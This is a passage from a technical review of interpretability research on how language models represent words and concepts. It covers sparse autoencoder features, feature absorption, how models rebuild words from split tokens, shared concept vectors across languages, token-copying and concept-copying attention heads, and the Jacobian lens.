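Features for words and for concepts can occur in the same layer. For the text "John says, 'I want to be alone right now.' John feels", the model predicts "sad". Some of the most active features were word features, which responded to "alone" or to "be" in phrases such as "want to be". But the two features whose removal most reduced the model's preference for "sad" over "happy" were concept features, which represented the wish to be alone and sadness.

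### Why training on single positions favours surface features

Autoencoders often find word features partly because of what they are trained to do. *Tokenized SAEs* (Dooms and Wilhelm, 2025) gives two reasons, based on GPT-2 Small. First, the current token and the one or two before it determine most of a hidden state. Hidden states recomputed from only the last three tokens were generally close to the originals in every layer. Second, some short sequences of tokens are more than a million times as frequent as others.

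Training averages the reconstruction error over all positions. If a common word fills 1% of positions and a concept is present in 0.01%, the same reduction in error per position lowers the average a hundred times as much for the word as for the concept. An autoencoder with a limited number of features will therefore represent common words first. Dooms and Wilhelm estimate that 35–45% of the features in a widely used set of GPT-2 autoencoders mainly reconstruct common single tokens, and that almost 70% mainly reconstruct common token pairs. Cho and colleagues found far fewer single-token features in the same set because they counted a feature only if one word dominated its activations.

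As a remedy, Dooms and Wilhelm added a table with one learned vector per token. The autoencoder gets the vector for the current token for free, and its features only have to represent what the context adds:

x̂ = b + Σ f_i d_i + lookup(current token)

This gave equally good reconstructions with about 25% fewer active features. Fewer than 5% of the features responded to any single token presented alone. In a blind rating of 20 features per autoencoder, from 1 (single tokens) to 5 (deep meaning), one design's average rose from 1.7 to 3.0. The sample is small, and the older GPT-2 autoencoder scored 2.5 without the table.

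In *Beyond Token Scale*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) instead changed the input, training autoencoders on hidden states from layer 21 of Qwen3.5-9B averaged over passages of 32 to 512 tokens. One version reconstructs the average of its own passage, and another predicts the average of the neighbouring passage, which may cover the same subject in other words.

Wang and colleagues illustrate the problem with the word "wait", which often appears when a model abandons one line of reasoning and tries another. A feature trained on single positions may respond to "wait" in "Please wait by the entrance" and miss the change of plan in "The route is blocked; let's return and try another". After they removed such cue words, the version that reconstructs its own passage still detected 66% of these changes of plan, while both autoencoders trained on single positions detected fewer than 5%. In a random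 sample of 1,000 features, 34.8% had a stable meaning that no simple surface pattern could explain, compared with 17.2% for a standard autoencoder.

All these autoencoders describe the same layer of the same model, so the proportion of word features in a dictionary doesn't measure the proportion of word directions in the model. Training on passage averages is also biased, because an average emphasises whatever persists through a passage and can't show which word introduced an idea. This training suits topics better than the meaning of one word in one place.

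### Feature absorption

A feature with a clear interpretation can still fail to activate on some words that fit it. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) studied this with first letters, where the correct answer is always known. In layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B, one feature activates on most tokens that start with "s" but not on " short", where a separate feature for "short" activates instead.

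The sparsity penalty causes this. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" have perpendicular directions of length 1. The word "short" always starts with S, so its hidden state contains both directions.

| Way of describing "short" | Active features | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| "starts with S" and "short" separately | 2 | 2λ |
| One feature whose direction is the sum of the two | 1 | 1.41λ |

Both descriptions are exact, but the second uses fewer active features, so training favours it. The feature for "short" has absorbed the general one, which must stay inactive on this word. Chanin and colleagues reproduced this with four artificial concepts in 50 dimensions. The autoencoder recovered all four when they occurred independently. But when one concept occurred only with another, the feature for the more general concept stopped activating whenever the specific concept was present.

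They also confirmed that the model uses the absorbed part. The "short" feature's direction has a cosine of only 0.12 with the direction a probe found for "starts with S", about a fifth of the main feature's. But the "short" feature is about five times as active on this token, so it contributes roughly as much along the probe's direction. Removing the "short" feature strongly reduced the model's ability to name the first letter. When they first took out the feature's component along the probe's direction, removing the rest had no significant effect.

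Because of absorption, a word's feature can represent more than the word's meaning. The direction for "short" includes information about spelling, and probably other properties that always accompany the word. An inactive general feature is also only weak evidence that the model is missing the general concept. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of public ones. It was more common in autoencoders with more features and in those that allowed fewer features to be active at a time.

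Spelling can also split a concept more visibly, into separate features. In the first layer of Gemma-2-2B, one feature responds to tokens that start with a lower-case "l" and another to tokens that start with a capital "L". This feature splitting is less of a problem because a researcher can find both features and combine them.

### What depends on the size of the dictionary

Larger autoencoders split concepts into more features. Templeton and colleagues found one feature for San Francisco in their smallest autoencoder, two in the next and eleven in the largest. All three autoencoders decompose the same hidden states, so none of these counts is the number of San Francisco directions in the model.

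Whether a concept has its own feature depends mainly on how often the concept occurs. Among chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, a concept was more likely than not to have one if its frequency was above a threshold slightly below one divided by the number of features in use. The largest autoencoder had 34 million features, but only about 12 million were in use, and the other 65% never became active on a sample of ten million tokens. By this rule, an autoencoder would need about a billion features in use before it was likely to have one for a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens.

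A missing feature doesn't show that the model lacks the concept. Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them. A larger dictionary might have features for the others, or the autoencoder may represent each of them with a combination of broader features, just as "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" together identify New York City.

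Sparse autoencoders also can't test whether concepts are directions, because they can only return directions. For example, if a model arranges the days of the week in a circle, an autoencoder could still return seven features, one per day.

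## Experiments that change a word's written form and keep its meaning

If a concept has its own direction, a model should produce much the same vector however the word is written. Researchers have tested this by cutting words into unusual pieces, adding typos and switching languages. The resulting inputs usually have little in common, so any agreement between their later vectors has to come from the model's layers. For example, Llama 2's tokenizer cuts "Hawaii" into two tokens and "hawaii" into four, as Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) note in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*.

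### The whole word at its last piece

A token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the last piece of a split word is the first position where the model can have a vector for the whole word. In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) looked for that vector. They split words that have their own token into two to five pieces, such as "cats" into "ca" and "ts", and gave Llama 2 7B the pieces after the 100 tokens that preceded the word in the original text. At each layer, they compared the last piece's hidden state with all the input embeddings. At layer 15, the best match was the original word's embedding for over 80% of words, and 93.2% of words matched in at least one layer. The model did worse with typos, which also break a word into unfamiliar pieces. About 40% of misspelled words matched the correctly spelled word's embedding at the best layer, and 66% matched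 in at least one layer.

Words that have no token of their own, such as "unhappiness", need a different test because they have no embedding to compare against. Kaplan and colleagues used Patchscopes, as Reif and colleagues did for word variants, to check whether the model could write out all of a word's pieces from the last piece's hidden state. The model did so for 64% of words with hidden states from layers 5 to 7. Among the words it could write out from any layer, most needed three to five layers, although some needed up to 15.

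The method failed at every layer for the other 22.6% of these words. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that the model has no stored representation for them. But the model could have one and still fail, because the method requires it to accept an unfamiliar kind of vector as input and then spell out the word.

A simpler experiment supports the idea that the model distinguishes words from other strings. Kaplan and colleagues made nonwords by shuffling the pieces of 10,000 real words, keeping each piece in a position where it normally occurs. A classifier that used only the nearest neighbours of the last piece's hidden state could hardly tell real words from nonwords in the first layers, but reached 89% accuracy at layer 13. With the second-to-last piece, it reached only 61%. The higher accuracy therefore depends on having the complete word, so the classifier is probably not just detecting common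 sequences of pieces.

The vector for a whole word is more than an average of its pieces. Kaplan and colleagues added new entries to Llama 2's vocabulary for words it normally splits. They used a linear map to convert each word's hidden state into an embedding, then briefly trained a correction while keeping the rest of the model fixed. On Arabic Wikipedia text, the model then predicted 53.2% of tokens correctly, compared with 53.5% before the change. When they instead built the new entries from the average embedding of each word's pieces, accuracy fell to 21.1%.

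### How attention finds the right pieces

To combine "sap" and "iens" into "sapiens", the model has to move information from the first piece to the second. Attention blocks do this with several heads, each computing its own weights for reading from earlier positions. In Llama 2, the last piece of a two-piece word gives the first piece a high weight in the first two or three layers, after which the weight drops by up to 90%. Single-token words give the word before them much less weight in the early layers and more in later ones.

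Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, showed that part of this behaviour is visible in the weights of the smallest GPT-2, without running the model on any text. In its first layer, the score that decides how much position i reads from position j is

score(i, j) = x_i W x_jᵀ + b x_jᵀ, where x_i = (e_i + p_i) / r_i

Here e_i is the token's input embedding, p_i is a learned vector for its position in the text, and r_i is a number that rescales their sum. W and b are a matrix and a vector specific to the head. Multiplying this out gives six terms. Apart from the rescaling, one of them, e_i W e_jᵀ, depends only on the two tokens, so researchers can compute it for every pair in the vocabulary.

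For the current token "iens", one head gives its highest score among all 50,257 tokens to " sap" and its second highest to "Al", as in "Aliens". For " Jackson", the top three are " Peter", " Jesse" and " Michael", so the same head links parts of words and parts of names. Over the whole vocabulary, it tends to give higher scores to pairs that are common in web text, with an average AUC of 0.88. The two terms that depend only on position favour nearby tokens. Combined with the token scores, they direct attention to a nearby piece that fits the current one.

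This explains how GPT-2 could find the right piece, but not how it builds the word. Kamoda and colleagues also note that their analysis covers only one layer and that they can't explain why the head's preference for the preceding token would switch off when a word is complete.

### One word as one token and as two

Busigin and Pinter (2026) examine the second step more closely in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*. They ran Llama 2 7B twice on each of 8,933 words that have their own token in the model, once with the word as a single token and once with it split into two pieces. They measured the cosine similarity between the two hidden states at layer 30, taking the split word's hidden state from its last piece. They number the model's 32 layers from zero, so layer 30 is the second to last, just before the model reshapes the hidden state to predict the next token.

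"Advanced" shows how much the split matters. After "ad" + "vanced", the model's predictions, such as "technology", are nearly the same as after the single token. After "advance" + "d", it predicts "raft" and "iet", as if the "d" were the start of "draft" or "diet". These are some of the most extreme cases among other words:

| Word | Split with high similarity | Split with low similarity |
|---|---|---|
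| shown | sh + own: 0.96 | show + n: 0.29 |
| median | med + ian: 0.92 | media + n: 0.26 |
| gender | g + ender: 0.98 | ge + nder: 0.36 |
| cried | c + ried: 0.92 | cr + ied: 0.29 |

Splitting a word at a grammatical boundary can make it harder for the model to put back together than splitting it elsewhere. The model fails to combine "advance" + "d" and "show" + "n", even though both splits separate a verb from its ending. This is probably because a piece like "vanced", from a different split, occurs in very few words and so helps identify the word, while a single letter can occur in thousands.

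Most splits give a much higher similarity than those in the last column. Even the lowest fifth averaged 0.65, and the highest fifth averaged 0.97. When similarity was higher, the model was also more likely to make the same top prediction for the next token as it did for the unsplit word. The two predictions matched in 78% of cases in the highest fifth and 24% in the lowest.

### Separating the two steps

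To find out which model components build a word's representation, Busigin and Pinter paired successful splits with failed ones that share a piece. "Po" + "or" gives a vector close to that of "poor" (similarity 0.91), but "err" + "or" gives one far from that of "error" (0.48). Both splits end in "or", so the last piece starts with the same embedding, and only attention can bring in the information that distinguishes the two cases.

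They then took the attention block's output at "or" in layer 1 from the run on "po" + "or" and patched it into the run on "err" + "or". They compared the resulting hidden state at layer 30 with the usual one for "poor". Over 6,409 such pairs, the average similarity to the successful word rose from 0.44 to 0.69. A successful split reaches 0.91, so the patch closed 53% of the gap (0.25 out of 0.47).

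In another 6,254 pairs, the two words share their first piece instead. The split works for "fo" + "lder", with a similarity of 0.94, but not for "fo" + "od", with 0.51. Attention reads from the same first piece in both runs, and its outputs in layer 1 are almost identical, with an average cosine of 0.95. The embedding of the last piece differs, and the feed-forward block has to combine it with the information from the first.

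| Design | Example | Gap closed by patching layer-1 attention | Gap closed by patching the feed-forward output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same last piece | po + or, err + or | 53% | 28% at most (layer 2) |
| Same first piece | fo + lder, fo + od | 1% | 53% (layer 1) |

Together, the two designs suggest that attention in layer 1 carries information about the first piece to the last one, and that the feed-forward block then combines information from the two pieces. Either patch also changes what the model predicts. With the attention patch, the top prediction matched that of the successful word in 27.6% of cases, up from 3.5%. A patch from an unrelated word raised the match rate only to 3.9%.

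Some of this effect could come from ordinary attention between neighbouring words. Busigin and Pinter therefore repeated the experiment with 1,000 two-word sequences such as "the cat" and "a cat". The attention patch closed 6.2% of the gap for these sequences, compared with 50.8% for split words on the same measure.

Attention gives the word's last piece something like a label for its first piece, and the word's own direction appears only after the feed-forward block. Three of the 32 heads account for most of attention's effect, and what they add has an average cosine of only 0.053 with the whole word's embedding.

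### Lookup or calculation

Kaplan and colleagues describe the feed-forward step as retrieval from an inner dictionary. They found feed-forward outputs that match the whole word's embedding a few layers before the hidden state does. When they removed these outputs from words split into pieces, such as "eat" + "ing", the share of words they could read from the last piece fell from 85% to 18%. Some of this drop was inevitable, because removing everything that resembles a word's embedding makes the embedding harder to find.

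Their test with capital cities is more convincing. Llama 2 named the capital correctly for 95% of countries when the country's name was one token, and for 88% when they split it into two tokens. Removing random feed-forward outputs lowered the accuracy for split names to 74%, and removing the same number of outputs that match the country's name lowered it to 41%. The model therefore relies on these matching outputs to answer a question about the country.

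Busigin and Pinter disagree with the dictionary account. They multiplied the feed-forward output in layer 1 by factors from 0 to 4. The similarity rose smoothly from 0.78 at zero to 0.95 at the normal strength, then declined. They argue that a lookup would show a threshold. But scaling the output of a lookup would also have a gradual effect. Changing the feed-forward block's input in small steps, for instance from "err" to "po", would be a better test.

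Without layer 1's feed-forward output, the last piece still ends up fairly close to the whole word (0.78), so that output accounts for only part of the similarity.

### Longer words and other models

Words split into more pieces take more layers to process, but the number of layers doesn't grow in proportion to the number of pieces. Busigin and Pinter patched the entire hidden state at the last piece, one layer at a time, and recorded the first layer at which this closed 80% of the gap. In Llama 2, this was layer 2 for words of two pieces, layer 5 for three and layer 6 for six. The middle pieces pass information along. In five-piece words, each middle piece matters for a span of two to three layers, which shifts about one layer deeper with each position.

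They found the same two steps in all twelve models they tested, but the number of layers varied with how the models represent position:

| How the model represents position | Models | First layer to close 80%, two pieces | Four pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotary (RoPE) | GPT-J, three Pythia models, Llama 2, Gemma 2 | 1–3 | 5–6 |
| Distance penalty (ALiBi) | BLOOM | 5 | 17 |
| One learned vector per position | two OPT models, GPT-Neo, two GPT-2 models | 5–10 | 11–17 |

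RoPE and ALiBi make attention depend directly on the distance between two tokens, so a model can easily read from the previous token. With a learned vector for each position, the model must first identify which token that is. This fits the difference between GPT-J, which uses RoPE and takes until layer 1, and GPT-Neo, which uses learned position vectors and takes until layer 5. The two models share a tokenizer and training data, but GPT-J is more than four times as large, which could also explain the difference. Busigin and Pinter haven't tested the position explanation directly.

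GPT-2 identifies the pieces of a word well before it represents the whole word. Kamoda and colleagues found that a head in the first layer of the smallest GPT-2 already attends more to matching pieces, but in the two larger versions, patching the hidden state after layer 1 closes only 2.3% of the gap.

These results apply only to words that have a single-token form, since the method needs one for comparison. This leaves out rare words, technical terms and most names, for which detokenization matters most. The model could also represent a split word with a different vector that works just as well, which the method would count as a failure. The twelve models are fairly small, with at most 7.1 billion parameters.

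### What happens to the pieces

Once a word's last token holds a vector for the whole word, the identities of the individual tokens may no longer matter. Feucht and colleagues tested whether hidden states still encode them. They trained linear probes on hidden states from Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B to identify the current token and its neighbours, and applied them to the last tokens of names such as "Star Wars" and of Wikipedia words split into several tokens. At most positions, the probes could still identify the current and previous tokens after the early layers. At the last token of a name or split word, accuracy dropped sharply in those layers for both the current and previous tokens, such as "Wars" and "Star" in "Star Wars".

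Feucht and colleagues call this erasure, but information that a linear probe can't find may still be present in another form. In Kaplan and colleagues' experiments, the same model could write out all the pieces of most split words from a single hidden state at layers 5 to 7, so it can't have lost those pieces. It seems more likely that the hidden state no longer has separate directions for "Star" and "Wars" of the kind the probes learned from ordinary text, and that the model can work out the spelling from its vector for the whole phrase.

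The drop in accuracy is a poor way to identify which phrases a model treats as units. Feucht and colleagues used a score based on it to divide 500 Wikipedia articles into segments. For Llama 2, this produced about 1,800 sequences, 44.9% of which were words or names split into several tokens, but it found fewer than 2% of the split words in the articles. For Llama 3, only 5% of the sequences were split words or names, although some of the others were plausible units, such as "gold medalists". Llama 3's vocabulary is four times as large, so it splits fewer words.

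### Answering questions in unusual tokens

A model that can rebuild words from arbitrary pieces should also be able to answer questions split into such pieces. In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this with three models trained to follow instructions. They kept the text of 20 benchmarks the same but split it into smaller tokens than usual, either at random or into single characters. They report the average share of its normal score that each model kept.

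| Model | Random pieces | Single characters |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 73.1% | 62.0% |

The tokenizer would never produce these sequences, so the models can't have memorised them as spellings of each word. But the percentages overstate how robust the models are, because a model can get some answers right by guessing. On an easy science test, OLMo 2's accuracy fell from 85.4% to 36.4% when the text was split into single characters. Most of the questions have four options, so it did only a little better than guessing.

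Llama 3.1 does better on some tasks when the text is split into unusual tokens. Splitting it into single characters raised the model's accuracy from 66.5% to 73.5% at counting letters, and from 68.6% to 82.9% at choosing the right description of a piece of code. Grouping the digits of long numbers from the right, so that the groups line up with thousands and millions, raised its accuracy at addition and subtraction from 36.5% to 70.2%. The model evidently has poorer access to a word's letters through the word's usual token than through separate characters. Detokenization therefore can't make all ways of writing a text equivalent, at least for tasks that depend on how the text is written.

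The written form also affects the style of the output. Zheng and colleagues gave models that had not yet been trained on instructions a request for a recipe for canjeero, a flatbread, split into single characters. One model responded with "I aam glade tio hear" and similar text. The response apparently reflected that someone was asking about hosting guests, but the model continued as if the text were full of misspellings. Training on instructions removed most of this problem. The hidden states must therefore contain some trace of how the text was written, as well as its meaning.

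### The same concept in several languages

Translation changes a word's form more than any split into tokens does. "Flower" and the Chinese "花" share no letters, so a vector that serves both can't depend on spelling. Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, used the logit lens to look for such a vector in Llama 2. They gave the model four French words with their Chinese translations, then "fleur" without a translation. In the first half of the layers, neither "花" nor "flower" had a noticeable probability. The probability of "flower" then rose sharply, even though the prompt contained no English, and "花" overtook it only in the last layers. In the largest version, which has 80 layers, English led in layers 41 to 70.

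The detour also occurred when the model had to fill in a missing word in a Chinese text, so translation itself doesn't explain it. English made up about 90% of Llama 2's training data and Chinese 0.13%, so the model might be converting everything to English words.

The logit lens can't establish that, because it can only return tokens. If the hidden state represents the concept of a flower independently of any language, the lens will still show whichever word is closest. Wendler and colleagues measured how close the hidden states are to the output embeddings as a whole. Up to layer 70, the closeness was only about 20% of that between the output embeddings, and it rose to 30% when Chinese tokens became more likely than English ones. Most of the hidden state therefore lies in directions that have little effect on the choice of the next word. They conclude that the middle layers work with concepts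 that are closer to English words than to words in other languages, but do not work in English itself.

Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, tested this idea with patching. One prompt asked Llama 2 7B to translate "book" from German to Italian, and the other to translate "lemon" from French to Chinese. They copied the hidden state at the last position of the first prompt into the second, at one layer at a time. The result depended on the layer:

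| Layer of the patch | Model's answer |
|---|---|
| 0–11 | "lemon" in Chinese |
| 12–16 | "lemon" in Italian |
| 17–31 | "book" in Italian |

In the middle range of layers, the patch changed the language but not the concept. By layer 12, the last position holds information about which language to write in, but it doesn't hold the concept until a few layers later. Dumas and colleagues mention that Fierro and colleagues found the opposite order when models recall facts, so the order seems to depend on the task.

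To change the concept and keep the language, they instead patched the last token of the word to be translated, and the model answered with the Chinese word for "book". They replaced the hidden states at a starting layer and every later layer, which worked for any starting layer up to 15. Around that layer, the last position in the prompt stops taking information from the word. The vector for "book" is therefore usable in another language pair by about the middle of the network, but the experiment doesn't show when it forms.

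A vector for the German word could still be specific to German, if the model has a separate way of translating each pair of languages. To test this, Dumas and colleagues averaged the hidden states for the same concept from five prompts, with input words in German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian. If the vectors were specific to each language, the average should be a confusing mixture. Instead, the average made the correct Chinese answer more likely than a single vector did. Averaging over different prompts in the same two languages didn't help in this way, so the benefit came from combining languages. The same improvement appeared in five other models, including Aya 23, a model trained to be multilingual.

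The average could work better even if each vector also contains information specific to its language. Suppose each vector is the sum of a shared part of length 1 and a language-specific part of length 1, with all these parts at right angles to one another. A single vector then has a cosine of 0.71 with the shared part. In the average of five vectors, the language-specific parts have a combined length of only 0.45, so the cosine rises to 0.91, even though half of each original vector's squared length is specific to its language. The experiment therefore supports a shared direction for each concept but doesn't show how much else each vector contains.

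Neither the prompts used to compute the average nor the prompt that received it involved English, so the model can use the shared vector without any English text. The vector could still lie closer to English words than to words in other languages, so this result doesn't contradict Wendler and colleagues. Dumas and colleagues tested simple concepts, such as objects one could draw. They didn't test words that are hard to translate, like the German "Waldeinsamkeit", the feeling of being alone in the woods.

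### One written form with two meanings

The converse test keeps the written form and changes the meaning. "Bank" has the same input embedding in a text about rivers as in one about loans, so the model can separate the two meanings only after attention has brought in information from other words.

Busigin and Pinter's pairs with the same last piece are a small version of this test. "Or" has one embedding, but it becomes part of "poor" or "error" depending on the piece before it, and attention in layer 1 is the first component to make a substantial difference. Ordinary context seems to have its effect later, since patching the same attention block did far less for two-word sequences such as "the cat" than for split words. Busigin and Pinter also found a direction in layer 2 that predicts whether a split word will succeed. They derived it from words without context, and in that layer it worked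 almost as well for words in sentences. In deeper layers it worked much less well on sentences, because information from the rest of the sentence had accumulated at the last piece.

By the middle of the network, context can change how a model represents the same string. Templeton and colleagues found a feature for programming errors in the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to "rihgt" in code but not in an English sentence. The model therefore probably assembles a word in the first few layers and determines its meaning from context somewhat later. None of these experiments used words like "bank", so they don't show at which layer the meanings of such a word separate.

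Comparing "bank" in two sentences isn't enough to show that a model has separated its two meanings, because any difference in context changes the hidden state. The meanings are separated only if hidden states for the same meaning are closer to each other than to those for the other meaning, even when the surrounding words differ. The clues to the meaning also have to come before the word, because each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. In "The bank raised its interest rates", the clues come after "bank", so no layer can separate the meanings at that word, and the model has to do it at a later position. Feucht and colleagues give the similar example of "Space", which could be the start of "Space Needle", "Space Jam" or "Space Station".

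## Interventions that separate what a word means from how it is written

In the experiments in the last section, researchers changed a word's written form and looked for a vector that stayed the same. They can also change the model, for example by switching off some of its attention heads or copying their outputs into its run on another prompt. If meaning and spelling take separate paths through the network, they should be able to damage or replace one and keep the other. Related methods use the model's weights to find directions in the middle layers, including directions for phrases such as "black hole" that have no token of their own.

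### Heads that copy tokens and heads that copy words

Psychologists who study reading describe two routes from print to speech. One turns letters into sounds, and the other goes from the whole word to its meaning. A patient who had lost the first route after a brain injury read CANARY as "parrot" and COLLEGE as "school". In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) looked for a similar division in how language models copy text.

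Earlier work had found induction heads, which copy one token at a time. Suppose a text contains the bird name "waxwing", split into "w", "ax" and "wing", and later reaches another "w". An induction head attends to the earlier "ax" and makes it more likely as the next token. This works for any sequence, including nonsense, but it can't explain how a model translates "pommes de terre" as "potatoes", because the pieces of the two don't correspond. Feucht and colleagues therefore searched for heads that copy whole words, in three steps:

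1. They wrote a series of random tokens followed by a name of several tokens, then repeated the random tokens and the name's first token. With "waxwing" as the name, the prompt ends in "w" and the model should continue with "ax".
2. They made a second version of the prompt with different random tokens in the first half, which leaves the model nothing to copy.
3. They patched one head's output from the first version into the second, at the position just before the final "w", and measured how much more likely "ax" became.

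The prompt already supplies "w", the token after the patched position, so a head can make "ax" more likely only if it carries information about more than the next token. A head's concept score is its average effect over 1,024 names. Its token score comes from the same procedure, but with random tokens in place of the name, and measures the head's effect on the next token.

A head could get a high concept score by copying any two tokens in a row. Some heads made the second of two random tokens more likely, but in all four models tested, the largest such effect was at most a third of the largest effect for names. The two scores were uncorrelated, and few heads ranked near the top on both.

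The two kinds of head also attend to different pieces of a word. When Llama 2 7B is about to copy "windowpane", which it splits into "window", "p" and "ane", the token heads attend to "window" and the concept heads to "ane". Kaplan and colleagues found a vector for the whole word at the last piece. But the division is not complete, because the head with the third-highest token score in Llama 2 also attends to the last pieces of words.

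### What the model loses without each kind of head

To see what the heads are for, Feucht and colleagues replaced the outputs of the highest-scoring ones with their average outputs on random text. They then gave the model a list of ten words and had it produce a matching list, which could be a copy, a translation or a list of synonyms or antonyms. For Llama 2, the results were as follows:

| Heads removed | Copying nonsense tokens | Copying English words | Translation, synonyms, antonyms |
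|---|---|---|---|
| Token heads | Fails | Still works | Still work |
| Concept heads | Still works | Still works | Get worse |

Each kind of damage spares the ability that the other destroys, so a general loss of ability can't explain the pattern. The model can still copy English words after either kind of damage because it can copy them by token or by meaning. Llama 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B behaved similarly, but removing token heads from Pythia 6.9B gave a less clear result. The separation was also weaker for single-token words, perhaps because a token head can copy the whole word.

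After Feucht and colleagues removed its 32 strongest token heads, Llama 2 paraphrased a sentence it was supposed to copy, dropping one phrase and moving another. Llama 3 8B replaced a Python loop with a more compact expression for the same operation. These are selected examples, and they chose 32 because removing more heads can stop the copying altogether. Still, the errors resemble the patient's "parrot" for "canary" in that they mostly preserve the meaning while changing the wording.

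### Changing the word but not the language

Dumas and colleagues had to patch activations at the word being translated to change the concept without changing the output language. Feucht and colleagues achieved the same result at the end of the prompt by patching only the outputs of the 80 strongest concept heads. They took these outputs from a prompt that translates "child" from Spanish to Italian and inserted them into a prompt that translates a different word from Japanese to Chinese. Llama 2 then produced the Chinese word for "child".

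Function vector heads, whose outputs carry information to later layers about which task the prompt's examples demonstrate, have the opposite effect. Patching their outputs from a French–English prompt into a German–Russian one made the model answer in English, but the answer still expressed the concept from the German–Russian prompt. The concept and the output language therefore reach the same position through largely different heads.

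The separation is partial here too, because the head with the highest concept score in each of the two Llama models is also its strongest function vector head. The experiment shows that a limited part of the network, 80 heads or about 8% of the total in Llama 2 7B, can carry a concept from one language pair to another, but the concept could take up many dimensions of those heads' output.

### Analogies through concept heads and token heads

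If concept heads pass on a word's meaning without its spelling, their weights should be able to filter spelling out of a hidden state. *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces* (Feucht, Wallace and Bau, 2025) uses this idea to repeat the word2vec analogy test on the hidden states of Llama 2 7B.

Once a head has chosen where to attend, it processes the hidden state x there in two linear steps. A value matrix V reduces the 4,096 numbers to 128, and an output matrix O expands them to 4,096 again. The product OVx is what the head adds to the position it is copying to. Feucht and colleagues added up these products for the 80 strongest concept heads:

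L = O₁V₁ + O₂V₂ + … + O₈₀V₈₀

They built a second matrix from the 80 strongest token heads in the same way. The heads come from different layers, so no single layer of the model computes this sum, but they found by experiment that it still works.

To get a vector for "Athens", they ran the model on "She travelled to Athens" and multiplied the last hidden state by L. They did the same for "Greece", "China" and "Beijing", and tested whether Athens − Greece + China was closer to "Beijing" than to any other word in the task. The candidates are only the words in the task, not a whole vocabulary, which makes this test easier than the original. But the words in the question are also allowed as answers, as in Linzen's version, which makes it harder.

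Accuracy was 47% with raw hidden states and 80% with the concept-head matrix. The paper gives these figures next to the Athens and Beijing example without specifying which questions they cover, so they may not be averages over all the relations. For capital cities, the arithmetic did as well as the model itself did when answering the same questions after five examples.

The token heads did better on relations that involve spelling, such as coding − code + dance = dancing. Plural nouns worked with either matrix, but verb forms such as "searches" worked only with the token heads, possibly because the "-s" reflects agreement with the subject and adds nothing to the verb's meaning. For adverbs, comparatives and superlatives, neither matrix clearly beat the sum over all the model's heads. Accuracy was lower for present participles than for capitals, and the wrong answer was often one of the words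 in the question.

A word's hidden state thus seems to contain at least two arrangements of the vocabulary. In one, "Athens" relates to "Greece" as "Beijing" does to "China", and in another, "coding" relates to "code" as "dancing" does to "dance". Raw hidden states mix the two, which may explain some of the weak contrast directions researchers have found in them.

The full matrices discard nothing. Each head's product has a rank of at most 128, so its outputs lie in at most 128 dimensions, but the 80 heads have 10,240 between them, more than enough to fill the 4,096-dimensional space. Feucht and colleagues therefore kept only the r strongest dimensions of each matrix and set the rest to zero. Accuracy held up with r as low as 256, a sixteenth of the space. The relations together therefore need at most 256 dimensions, and the step from country to capital could still be close to a single direction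 within them.

Some relations, such as opposites, can't work this way with any matrix. If adding a vector d led from every word to its opposite, then "possible" + d would equal "impossible" and "impossible" + d would equal "possible". Adding d twice would have no effect, so d would have to be zero. Feucht and colleagues use this argument to explain the poor results on opposites. It is less convincing for the original word2vec pairs, because they all go from a plain word to its negated form, as in "likely" and "unlikely", and a fixed direction for negation could handle that.

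A single step also can't fit relations in which many words share one answer, such as words and their first letters or cities and their states. The token heads still did much better than raw hidden states at finding a word's first letter, though Feucht and colleagues count this task as a failure. Relations such as national parks and their states also failed, perhaps because they depend on facts the model retrieves in later layers.

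### A middle-layer direction for every token

The concept-head matrix filters hidden states but doesn't identify which direction in them stands for "spider". The logit lens provides one such direction, but it skips the remaining layers. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) instead measure what the remaining layers do on average, and call the result the Jacobian lens, or J-lens.

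They start by asking how a small change to a hidden state h at position t would change the final hidden state at the same position or a later one, t′. The answer is a matrix of derivatives, the Jacobian, which has an entry for every pair of coordinates. Averaging it over positions and 1,000 prompts gives one matrix per layer:

J = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(t), for t′ ≥ t

The lens then scores every token in the vocabulary:

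lens(h) = softmax(U · norm(J h))

Here U is the table of output embeddings and norm is the model's usual rescaling before the last step. If J left every vector unchanged, this would be the logit lens.

Apart from the rescaling, the score of a token with output embedding u is u · (J h), which equals (Jᵀu) · h. So Jᵀu is the token's direction in the middle layer. For example, suppose the output embedding of "apple" is (1, 0) and the remaining layers on average swap the two coordinates. The middle-layer direction for "apple" is then (0, 1). The logit lens would use (1, 0) instead, so it would not detect the part of h that lies along (0, 1).

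Gurnee and colleagues tested whether Anthropic's Claude models use these directions. When Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the J-lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the amounts of the hidden state that lay along the "spider" and "ant" directions and left the rest unchanged, the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 similar prompts, these swaps produced the intended answer 54% of the time in Haiku 4.5 and 70% in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

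The directions come from tokens, but they can also affect other ways of writing the same concept. When asked in Chinese for the opposite of "small", the model answered with the Chinese word for "big", while the lens also showed the English words "big" and "bigger". Replacing the directions for these English words with those for "long" and "longer" changed the answer to the Chinese word for "long". This fits Wendler and colleagues' finding that the middle layers are biased towards English.

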